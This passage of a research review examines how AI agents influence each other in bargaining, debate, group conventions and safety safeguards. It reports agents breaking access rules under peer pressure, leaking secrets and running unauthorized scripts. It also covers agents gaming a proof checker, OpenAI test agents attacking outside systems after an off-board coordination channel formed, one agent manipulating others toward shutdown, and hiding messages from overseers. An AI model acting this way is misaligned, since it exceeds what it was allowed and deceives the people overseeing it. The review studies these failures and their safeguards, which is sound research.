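Ability has a clearer effect in bargaining, where an agent can gain by holding out for a better price as well as by persuading the other side. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Each received a $100 budget and an agent that traded for them on Slack without asking for approval. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

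People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

The price estimates compare the same items across runs, but trading partners were not assigned at random, so Opus may also have found better opportunities. Another of Anthropic's comparisons probably overstates the gap. Items that Opus sold to Haiku cost $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 for items sold between two Opus agents. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of having a Haiku buyer, and the rest probably comes from differences in the items sold.

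Anthropic reports that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher. This group is too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

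The price differences would also have been hard to spot. Participants averaged about 2.8 sales and 2.8 purchases per run, so having Haiku instead of Opus would have cost them roughly $15 in total. They saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, but did not know which model had represented them in each. No one lost money by having a weaker agent, because participants exchanged goods and money according to one of the all-Opus runs.

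Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its chance of selling an item or to the prices it got. In this market, the choice of model mattered more than the owner's instructions about how to bargain.

### Controlled negotiations

Two studies of simulated trade also found an advantage for stronger agents. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and homes. Their baseline was two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, trading with each other. When GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced the buyer, it paid 1% to 2% more. When one of them replaced the seller, the price was 7% to 14% lower. The paper describes the seller's loss as lower profit, but its table compares payments, so the loss as a share of profit would be larger. The average payment was over a million dollars, so homes dominate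 these percentages.

As in the scheduling task, the agent that held out most successfully did not always gain the most overall. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit because it combined good prices with a good rate of agreement.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used newer models and a more exact test. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. The two negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. If D is the number of units that customers turn out to want, the expected profits are

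seller: T − 30q

buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

The quantity determines how much the two can earn together, and the payment splits those earnings between them. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and the prompt states how much value each side loses for each round of delay.

Liang and Xu ran 480 negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5 mini and compared them with negotiations between each model and a copy of itself. The table gives the buyer's share of the joint profit.

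| | Buyer is GPT-5.2 | Buyer is GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| Seller is GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model took a larger share of the profit in both roles. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.2 as the buyer raised the buyer's share by 10.4 percentage points against a GPT-5 mini seller, but by only 2.7 against a GPT-5.2 seller. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out an average of 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5 mini. Unlike in the scheduling task, this did not prevent agreement. Every mixed pair reached a deal, and their joint profit was about as high as that of equally matched pairs.

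A stronger model does not always win against models from other companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max earned almost the full joint profit when negotiating with copies of itself, but as a seller it kept only 27.3% of the profit against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini took 66.7% as a buyer against the other two models and 47.9% as a seller. The way a model tends to make opening offers and concessions may matter as much as its general ability, and negotiations between copies don't reveal the effect of these tendencies because both sides share them.

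Which side bore the cost of delay affected the division more than the choice of model did. In the negotiations between the two GPT models, the buyer's share averaged about 67% when the prompt made delay costly for the seller and 26% when it made delay costly for the buyer. The largest difference between models was about 17 points. A weak agent instructed to be patient could therefore do better than a strong one under time pressure. Project Deal found no such effect from instructions, but its instructions specified a bargaining style rather than a cost of waiting.

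Weak agents can also lose money without any influence from a stronger one. When Liang and Xu paired each of nine models with a copy of itself, the three lowest-tier models, one from each company, accepted contracts with an expected loss for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, although they were instructed to reject such offers. The best model from each company never did. GPT-4o-mini did so most often, in 36.2% of its negotiations, and the buyer was usually the side with the expected loss. The buyer's calculation is harder because it must estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while the seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs.

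## Following the group in experiments and real incidents

An agent with one partner can respond only to that partner's words and actions. In a larger group, it also sees how many others hold a view and how they act on it. Several weak agents may therefore sway a strong one even if none of them argues well, and a strong agent that is right may be the only one in the group who holds its view.

### Strong models that give up right answers

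In a common form of debate between language models, several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. The majority answer counts as the group's. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B. A "stronger" model here is one that is more accurate when working alone. On a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8%, Llama 57.0% and Mistral 41.6%. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 93.2%, Llama 76.4% and Mistral 34.2%.

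The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote, in percent, before and after two rounds of debate. Each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

| Group | Everyday knowledge | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
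| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

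Each group has the same members before and after the debate, so any change in its performance comes from agents revising their answers. All ten groups did worse on everyday knowledge after debating.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Their evidence is much better for Llama than for GPT-4o-mini. Groups of two Llama agents and one weaker Mistral agent lost about 7 to 8 points on every test. Groups of three Llama agents lost about 4 points, so Mistral probably accounts for around half of the drop. Groups of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent lost only 1 point on average, which could be chance because the standard errors were roughly 1 to 3 points.

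When GPT-4o-mini was in the minority, the group's accuracy depended on its partners' ability. With two Mistral agents, the accuracy of the group's vote fell by 7 points on MMLU. With two Llama agents, it rose by 3 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K, probably because GPT-4o-mini corrected some of their mistakes. Even so, the group with Llama scored 68.0% on MMLU, almost 15 points below GPT-4o-mini alone.

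Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that, among agents that changed their answer, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it, and agents that had held out in the first round gave way more easily in the second. Stronger models were not reliably better at keeping right answers. On GSM8K, the strongest and weakest models both gave them up far less often than Llama, which ranked between them in ability.

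Giving way to two others is not always a mistake. Suppose GPT-4o-mini picks one answer to a question with four options, and two partners of equal accuracy a agree on another. If all three agents make mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong options, the probabilities that each option is right are proportional to

GPT-4o-mini's answer: 0.826 × ((1 − a)/3)²

the partners' answer: (0.174/3) × a²

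each of the other two: (0.174/3) × ((1 − a)/3)²

When two Mistral agents (a = 0.34) agree on an answer that differs from GPT-4o-mini's, GPT-4o-mini's answer has a 76% chance of being right and theirs has a 13% chance. With two Llama agents (a = 0.556), each answer has about a 47% chance. GPT-4o-mini should therefore keep its answer when two Mistral agents disagree with it, but give two Llama agents' shared answer the same weight as its own. In practice, two copies of one model often make the same mistake, so the Llama agents' answer deserves less weight than this. The agents in the experiment could not apply such a rule because the prompt did not tell them how accurate their partners were.

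The prompt also asked each agent to use the others' reasoning as advice and give an "updated answer", which invites changes. The experiment had no control in which agents reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. However, groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents hardly changed under the same wording, so the wording alone can't explain much of that model's changes in other groups.

Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not help, and in many cases it led them to abandon more correct answers. Wynn and colleagues had hoped that the payoff would counter a tendency to please others, but an agent that treats its partners' agreement as evidence would follow them in order to be correct.

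### How large a committed minority must be

A few agents that never change their own behavior can also change a group's. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, and its prompt does not mention a wider population. Even so, populations of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened within 15 rounds per agent.

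Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that all agreed on one of two letters, and added agents that always chose the other. They looked for the smallest committed minority that would get all the other agents to switch.

A committed minority can switch a population to a new letter, even though an agent that meets partners at random does best by using the more common one, because an agent with a short memory can easily get a misleading sample. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever letter most of its last five partners used. If 25% of the population is committed to the new letter, about 10% of the ordinary agents will have met at least three committed partners in their last five rounds. Those agents switch, which makes the new letter more common, and more agents then switch. In a large population that follows this rule, a committed minority of about 17% is enough to switch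 the population. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25%.

The language models' thresholds ranged from 2% to 67%. One committed agent converted a population of 48 running on Llama-3-70B, while Llama-2-70B needed a majority of 16 committed agents out of 24. Much of the range comes from which letter the committed agents had to replace. Each model's populations tended to settle on the same one of the two letters when they started from scratch, even though individual agents with empty memories showed no clear preference. A small minority could replace the less favoured letter, but the favoured one was much harder to replace. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents.

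The committed agents in these tests each followed a one-line rule, which required no ability, so a weak agent could influence strong ones this way. At the lake, a fisher that takes 20 tons every month whatever happens behaves like a committed agent, while partners that learn from experience can change. In the letter tests, however, neither letter was better than the other, so an agent gave up nothing by joining the minority. Agents that understood the harm of overfishing would have a reason to resist. The letter tests also used one model per population, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work.

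### A liar and a well-informed dissenter

Someone who disagrees with the rest of a group may be wrong, dishonest or the only one who knows the truth. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested how Claude models deal with a liar and with facts that only one member of a group knows.

In the first test, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it can't see. It relies on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that a scout might be unreliable. The listener can still find the liar, because a false report eventually contradicts honest ones. Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the scout lied more often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a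 listener that stops trusting the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it.

The second test uses what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must choose between two flats, A and B. All four know three advantages of A and one of B, and each also knows one advantage of B that nobody else knows. Each agent alone counts three advantages for A and two for B, so it prefers A. If they pool everything, they count three for A and five for B. The group can correctly choose B only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously.

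Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, each with four agents on the same model choosing between two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the agents could judge the evidence once they had it. The published scores do not distinguish failures where an agent kept its fact to itself from failures where the others heard the fact and ignored it.

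Making agents more sceptical would help with the liar but make hidden profiles harder. In both tests, an agent hears something from one source that conflicts with what the others suggest. Suppose an agent receives 100 such reports, half from liars and half from honest sources who know something the others don't. If it believes 80% of each, it accepts 40 lies and rejects 10 truths. If it believes only 30%, it accepts 15 lies but rejects 35 truths. It makes 50 mistakes either way. It can do better only by telling the two kinds of source apart, for example by remembering who has been right before.

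Anthropic makes the same point about human institutions. A court gives less weight to a witness with something to gain but still protects a lone witness, and reputation discourages lying without silencing people who disagree. Agents that meet for a single task have no record of each other's past behavior.

The most capable model did best in both tests, which suggests that ability helps an agent decide whom to believe. But all four members of each discussion ran on the same model, and the scouts were scripts. It remains unclear whether one Mythos 5 agent with the decisive fact could get three weaker agents to listen, or whether it would notice when a weaker agent had the decisive fact.

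### Ten scripted teammates

Other agents' actions can influence a model more than their arguments do. In October 2026, the security company Check Point published an experiment on rule-breaking, which its research engineer Viljami Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. Check Point has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software that blocks unsafe actions by AI agents, which the article recommends at the end.

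The tested agent, which ran on an unnamed "leading frontier model", worked in a finance team. It had to write a report that needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. To obey the rule, it had to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten scripted teammates. Laurmaa's team ran each condition hundreds of times and counted how often the agent opened the folder. They had adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, so the rate could rise or fall.

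| What the teammates did | Rule broken, without this | Rule broken, with this |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied and that several of them had read the file | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that a brief look would cost less than three blocked tasks | 33% | 9% |
| Asked for a favour in return for earlier help | 33% | 17% |
| One promised to obey the rule, then opened the folder | 33% | 48% |
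| Four promised to obey the rule, then opened the folder | 44% | 74% |
| Eight promised to obey the rule, then opened the folder | 44% | 98% |

All three kinds of argument made the agent follow the rule more often. When a teammate told it that it was choosing the worse option, it replied that the rule was "categorical". The teammates who reversed themselves asked for nothing and gave no reasons, yet the agent broke the rule more often when there were more of them. In a follow-up, real messages from agents that had broken the rule had as much effect as the scripted ones.

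Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like new information, whereas a teammate who argues for breaking the rule from the start is easy to recognise as applying pressure. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the possible causes. The insistent teammates also claimed to have read the file, so the agent had examples in that condition too. Unlike the reversing teammates, they pressed the agent and had never promised to obey. It would be useful to add a condition in which eight teammates open the folder from the beginning without urging anyone to follow.

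The agent may also have concluded that the rule had lapsed, rather than given in to its teammates. It explained its choice by citing an unverified message that the rule was no longer in force. Seeing eight teammates call the rule binding and then ignore it would make that message more believable. If the board had also shown a current notice from the administrator confirming the rule, an agent that still followed its teammates would have been conforming, not just updating its beliefs.

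In more than 400 violations that followed at least one reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. About 90% of those violations came with no explanation, so the finding rests on roughly 40 explanations. Even so, an investigator who read only the agent's own account would miss an influence that is obvious from comparing the conditions. Smith and colleagues similarly found that targets mentioned threats but never gave them as their reason for approving a request.

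One model in one scenario can't show how common this resistance to argument is. *승인은 나중에 받자* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 서울신문, describes a study by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere in which six models handled 3,360 office tasks. Some tasks added pressure from a fellow agent that recommended skipping a safety step, a memory of past exceptions, or a boss in a hurry. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases with none of these pressures, 60.1% with two combined and 50.3% with all three. A fellow agent's urging may therefore work when combined with other pressures even if it backfires alone, but these figures don't separate the effect of each pressure.

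Another experiment hints that more capable models may be better at resisting a group. AE Studio, a software and AI research company, asked agents on nine models to repair a pricing service while protecting a secret token. The agents could consult a forum of 24 other agents that had the solution but wanted the token and required newcomers to run a setup script. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, agents gave up the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leaked material.

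Price is only a rough guide to ability, and the models came from different developers that train them differently. The forum also offered something the agents needed, so they may have been making a trade rather than following the group. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, only 8 told their users unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. When asked, agents may therefore be better at reporting what they did than at identifying what led them to do it.

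### Cheating that spread, and objections to it

When agents respond to real partners instead of scripted ones, some follow a bad example and others object to it. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents had instructions not to cheat, but one discovered that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission, which turned a hard statement into a trivial one that the automatic checker accepted.

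Accepted submissions went into a shared library, where other agents read the code and worked out the trick. Some wrote it down in their notes, used it on other problems and passed it on in private messages. Others checked suspicious proofs, warned their colleagues, filed complaints and proposed repairs.

All 100 agents ran on the same model, so the difference between cheats and objectors probably comes from what each agent had read and done before. Agents learned from the library both that cheating worked and how to do it. An agent already willing to cheat would have needed only the instructions.

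### OpenAI's test agents and their peers

The same problem makes it hard to interpret an incident at OpenAI. Starting in May 2026, the company ran agents in separate sessions on deliberately hard cybersecurity tasks. The Jakarta Post's *When AI stops asking permission* (2026) reports that the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. They exchanged advice and divided up work, and after the traffic caused an outage on July 4, they rebuilt the message board within days. By mid-July, agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. US Senator Bernie Sanders, citing outside research, said the incident involved about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

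The best-known evidence of influence is a line that OpenAI researchers showed at a security conference in August. An agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, presents the line as part of the agent's private reasoning, while Laurmaa calls it a message. The difference matters because an agent writing to other agents may be trying to persuade them rather than recording its own motive.

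Unlike the agent in Check Point's experiment, this one mentioned its peers. But OpenAI picked the line for a talk, and nobody has published how many of the agents reasoned this way. In the same sentence, the agent gave another reason to go on, which was that it could not finish its task by permitted means.

Anderson thinks that agents spread the behaviour to each other but considers the strength of the effect unclear. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way around its task. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 agents are looking for one, and all 100 find the board, read that others are cheating, and then cheat. Each can point to its peers, even if all 100 would have cheated without the board. To measure the influence, OpenAI would have to compare agents that reached the same impasse with and without access to the board.

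Agents running on the same model can also act alike without any contact. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Hundreds of similar agents facing an impossible task may well arrive at the same bad idea independently.

Some agents also used methods that others had posted on the message board, which could explain why more of them succeeded, whether or not the board made them more willing to try. The incident is also a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker refusals, and it believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, had made them more willing to defer to others.

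None of these accounts compares the agents by model or skill, so we can't tell from the incident whether strong agents led weaker ones or the reverse. Similar reports from other laboratories don't provide that evidence either. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together cases with different causes. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents, for instance, began when tests were accidentally connected to the internet.

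### Six agents on two servers

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them misbehave. Four shared one chat server and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The other two agents, Doug and Mira, shared a second server and ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

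In one case, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After a routine reminder to check their email, the two agents posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that the researcher was making the same pattern of requests to both of them to explore their systems. Mira replied that it had become too comfortable with small favours and would stop granting such requests. Nobody had told Doug to warn anyone, so this is a good example of one agent making another more careful, at least in what Mira said. The case study does not include a later request that would test whether Mira kept its word.

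Doug and Mira also supported each other on weaker grounds. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the email and congratulated each other. But they had confirmed the owner's identity by asking the chat account that the email said was stolen. Their agreement added almost no evidence because both relied on the same flawed check, much as two copies of one model can agree on a wrong answer in a debate.

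On the other server, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time and added special days with their own rules. On one of these days, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, including by sending a manipulative email to one called Flux. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. This shows how bad instructions can travel from one agent to the next, but passing on a link influences another agent only if that agent acts on it.

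Shapira and colleagues present these as exploratory case studies. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and the researchers were looking for failures, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. The agents that influenced each other also did not differ in ability, since each server ran on a single model. Doug was more cautious than Mira about moving files even though both used Claude Opus 4.6. If Doug had run on a stronger model than Mira, readers could easily have mistaken its warning for an effect of ability.

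## Safeguards against harmful influence

Curvo and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could spread misinformation or lead others into harmful actions using the same methods that let a strong model persuade a weak one to fish less. They suggest, but did not test, three safeguards: clear agent identities, traceable logs of communication, and training that promotes cooperative and ethical behaviour. Other researchers have tested similar measures, along with several that change the rules of a game or the way a team divides its work.

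### Identities and logs

A clear identity would let an agent check who sent a message, which would block impersonation, one form of deception. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents checked a claim about their owner's identity by asking the account that an impostor had supposedly taken over. A reliable identity check would have settled the question, but it would not stop an agent from lying or making threats under its own name. If the check also revealed that the sender runs on a stronger model, a weaker agent might defer to the sender more.

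Identities are more useful with a record of past behaviour. The closest test of such records is in *CoopEval*, in which six models played four games that reward selfishness. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, one in which a player decides whether to trust another with an investment, and one in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points.

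In the reputation condition, an agent met new partners each round and saw what they had done in up to three earlier rounds. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The average score rose from 0.07 without records to 0.32 with them, on a scale where 0 means everyone behaves selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates. With a longer record that also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, the score was 0.23, although the margins of error overlap.

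The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner whose record showed it had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent therefore had little reason to build a good reputation. The records were complete and truthful, which a real reputation system could not guarantee.

Logs can help someone trace a lie or a threat after an agent sends it, but they can't stop it at the time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows how a log can reveal the cause of a failure. In one of its settings, personal assistants for 4 to 16 people arrange a shared food order or a group booking. One person makes an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the group often ignores it. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that finalised it had been sent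 the request, but the agent had the message in its context when it acted only 47% to 67% of the time. The rest of the time, it acted before the message reached it.

Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases, this time blocking the checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages. Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. Claude Sonnet 5 teams did so in 62%, compared with 30%. This is a good result for a simple check, but the check addresses neglected messages, not harmful ones.

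A log is most useful if it records what an agent saw and did, because agents often leave their peers' influence out of their own explanations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents could also hide messages inside innocent-looking text, that their communication could drift into a form people can't read, and that its volume could overwhelm the people meant to intervene.

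### Learning when to give way

Training agents to cooperate could in principle make them less willing to manipulate others, which would reduce all three forms of influence. *CoopEval* points out two weaknesses. First, each agent's owner has to choose to train or instruct it this way, and a group may include agents whose owners did not. Second, competition favours agents that take advantage of generous partners.

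A developer can instead train the agent being influenced. But a weak model trained only to resist persuasion would also reject good advice, such as the catch limit that GPT-4o-mini accepted at the lake.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train for both. Two small models discuss a trivia question, and at each turn the software generates several alternative replies, so the conversation branches like a tree. Each reply y gets a score

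s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), summed over the replies y′ that directly follow it

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if not. Suppose an agent has the right answer and its partner argues for a wrong one. A reply that holds firm and leads to two more right answers scores 3, while a reply that gives in and leads to no right answers scores 0. Training teaches the model to prefer the first. If the agent starts out wrong and its partner is right, giving in usually scores higher. The balanced training set has equal numbers of both kinds.

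The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show its accuracy on trivia questions before and after someone says they don't think the answer is right and asks if the model is sure.

| Training | Adopts misinformation | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Only to accept persuasion | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
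| Only to resist persuasion | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist was the hardest to misinform, and the challenge barely changed its accuracy. But its accuracy was already poor before the challenge and varied widely between training runs. Balanced training produced slightly less resistance to misinformation but preserved the model's original accuracy.

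Misinformation tests also overrate stubborn models, because a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues therefore built a test in which the model should resist in half of the cases and give way in the other half. A model that always kept its answer would score about 50%, as would one that always switched. Three models averaged 48.9% before balanced training, no better than these fixed rules. The training raised their average to 63.9%, but they still got more than a third of the cases wrong.

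The study also paired the 70B model with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Without balanced training, the pair's accuracy dropped by 8.7 percentage points when the wrong model answered first. The training largely removed this dependence on order and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. The 70B model scored about 73% alone on similar questions, so the training probably helped mainly by keeping the weaker model from lowering the stronger one's accuracy.

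A model with balanced training switches to a rival answer when it assigns that answer a high probability and its own a low one. This works for trivia, where the model has some knowledge of its own. It should help much less against lies the model can't check, such as a false claim about someone's calendar, and deception was very effective in that situation. The training also didn't cover threats or games in which the other agent gains from misleading its partner.

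### Contracts and mediators

Another approach is to change the agents' incentives rather than make them less selfish. *CoopEval* compared reputation with three other ways to do this. In repeated play, the same agents meet again and remember up to three earlier rounds. A mediator is a neutral program that follows a plan everyone can read and can act for any agent that hands over its decision. A contract moves points between agents based on what they do.

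In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a contract requires a lone defector to give its partner 2 points. The defector then gets 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so cooperating earns more points whatever the other agent does. A mediator can get the same result by cooperating for both agents if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent, so the other gains nothing by staying out and defecting.

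The agents had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, all of them voted, and the winning proposal became available for the game. For everything except reputation, the study tested every combination of models three times. A score below 0 means a model earned less than it would have if everyone had been selfish, and a score above 1 means it earned more than its share of full cooperation.

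| Condition | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 (GPT-5.2) |
| Reputation, short record | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 (Qwen3-30B) |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 (Gemini without reasoning) |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 (Gemini with reasoning) |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 (Gemini without reasoning) |

GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, is a clear case of a weaker player that others exploit. Without a mechanism, it was the only model that still cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game. It earned less than it would have in a completely selfish group, but every mechanism stopped the exploitation.

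Contracts performed best on average, but they gave GPT-4o about as much as repeated play did, and mediators gave it much less. Contracts and mediators also produced the widest gaps between models. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best choice, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A mechanism that relies on sound reasoning can therefore help a group while its weakest member benefits less than the others.

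*CoopEval* also simulated users who gradually switch to better-earning models. Scores under repeated play, mediators and contracts then rose to at least 0.99. The simulation replaces the weaker models, so the higher scores do not mean that those models learned to cooperate.

The voting stage is more encouraging for mixed groups. In most conditions, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and a single well-designed contract was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. A strong agent could thus help weak ones by drafting a good rule, which they only need to recognise and accept. But someone outside the game has to enforce the contract's payments.

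### Laws that agents write themselves

An enforceable rule could limit a greedy fisher's catch even if nobody persuades it to take less. Rehm tested this in a version of GovSim in which five agents discuss the fishery and write laws as short Python programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and a law with majority support runs automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

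With a full-sized lake, 30 of 40 runs with laws (75%) lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without laws. The improvement is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the most, from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

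Laws did not make up for a real shortage. After the lake shrank, it could sustain a catch of only 28 tons a round, but the five agents needed 35. Laws raised the number of successful runs from zero to one in 40. Letting the agents reason at length, or starting them with 100 tons in a common treasury, raised it to 11 in 40.

Writing laws also gives agents a new way to influence each other. Rehm tested two versions of a law that expels a member, differing only in when the expulsion takes effect. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the ballot showed that a named agent would be expelled immediately, compared with 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so that the ballot named nobody. Among voters who saw the full code, 35% supported the delayed version and 4% the immediate one.

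The voters were mostly not deceived, since two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in their own reasons. The framing changed their votes. A capable agent could use the same technique to pass a law that harms others without lying. In a mixed group, the strongest programmer might also write most of the laws, but every run in this study used a single model.

### Making one agent responsible for safety

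A team can also cause harm without anyone intending it, because each agent leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. Each team ran on one of five Claude models. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

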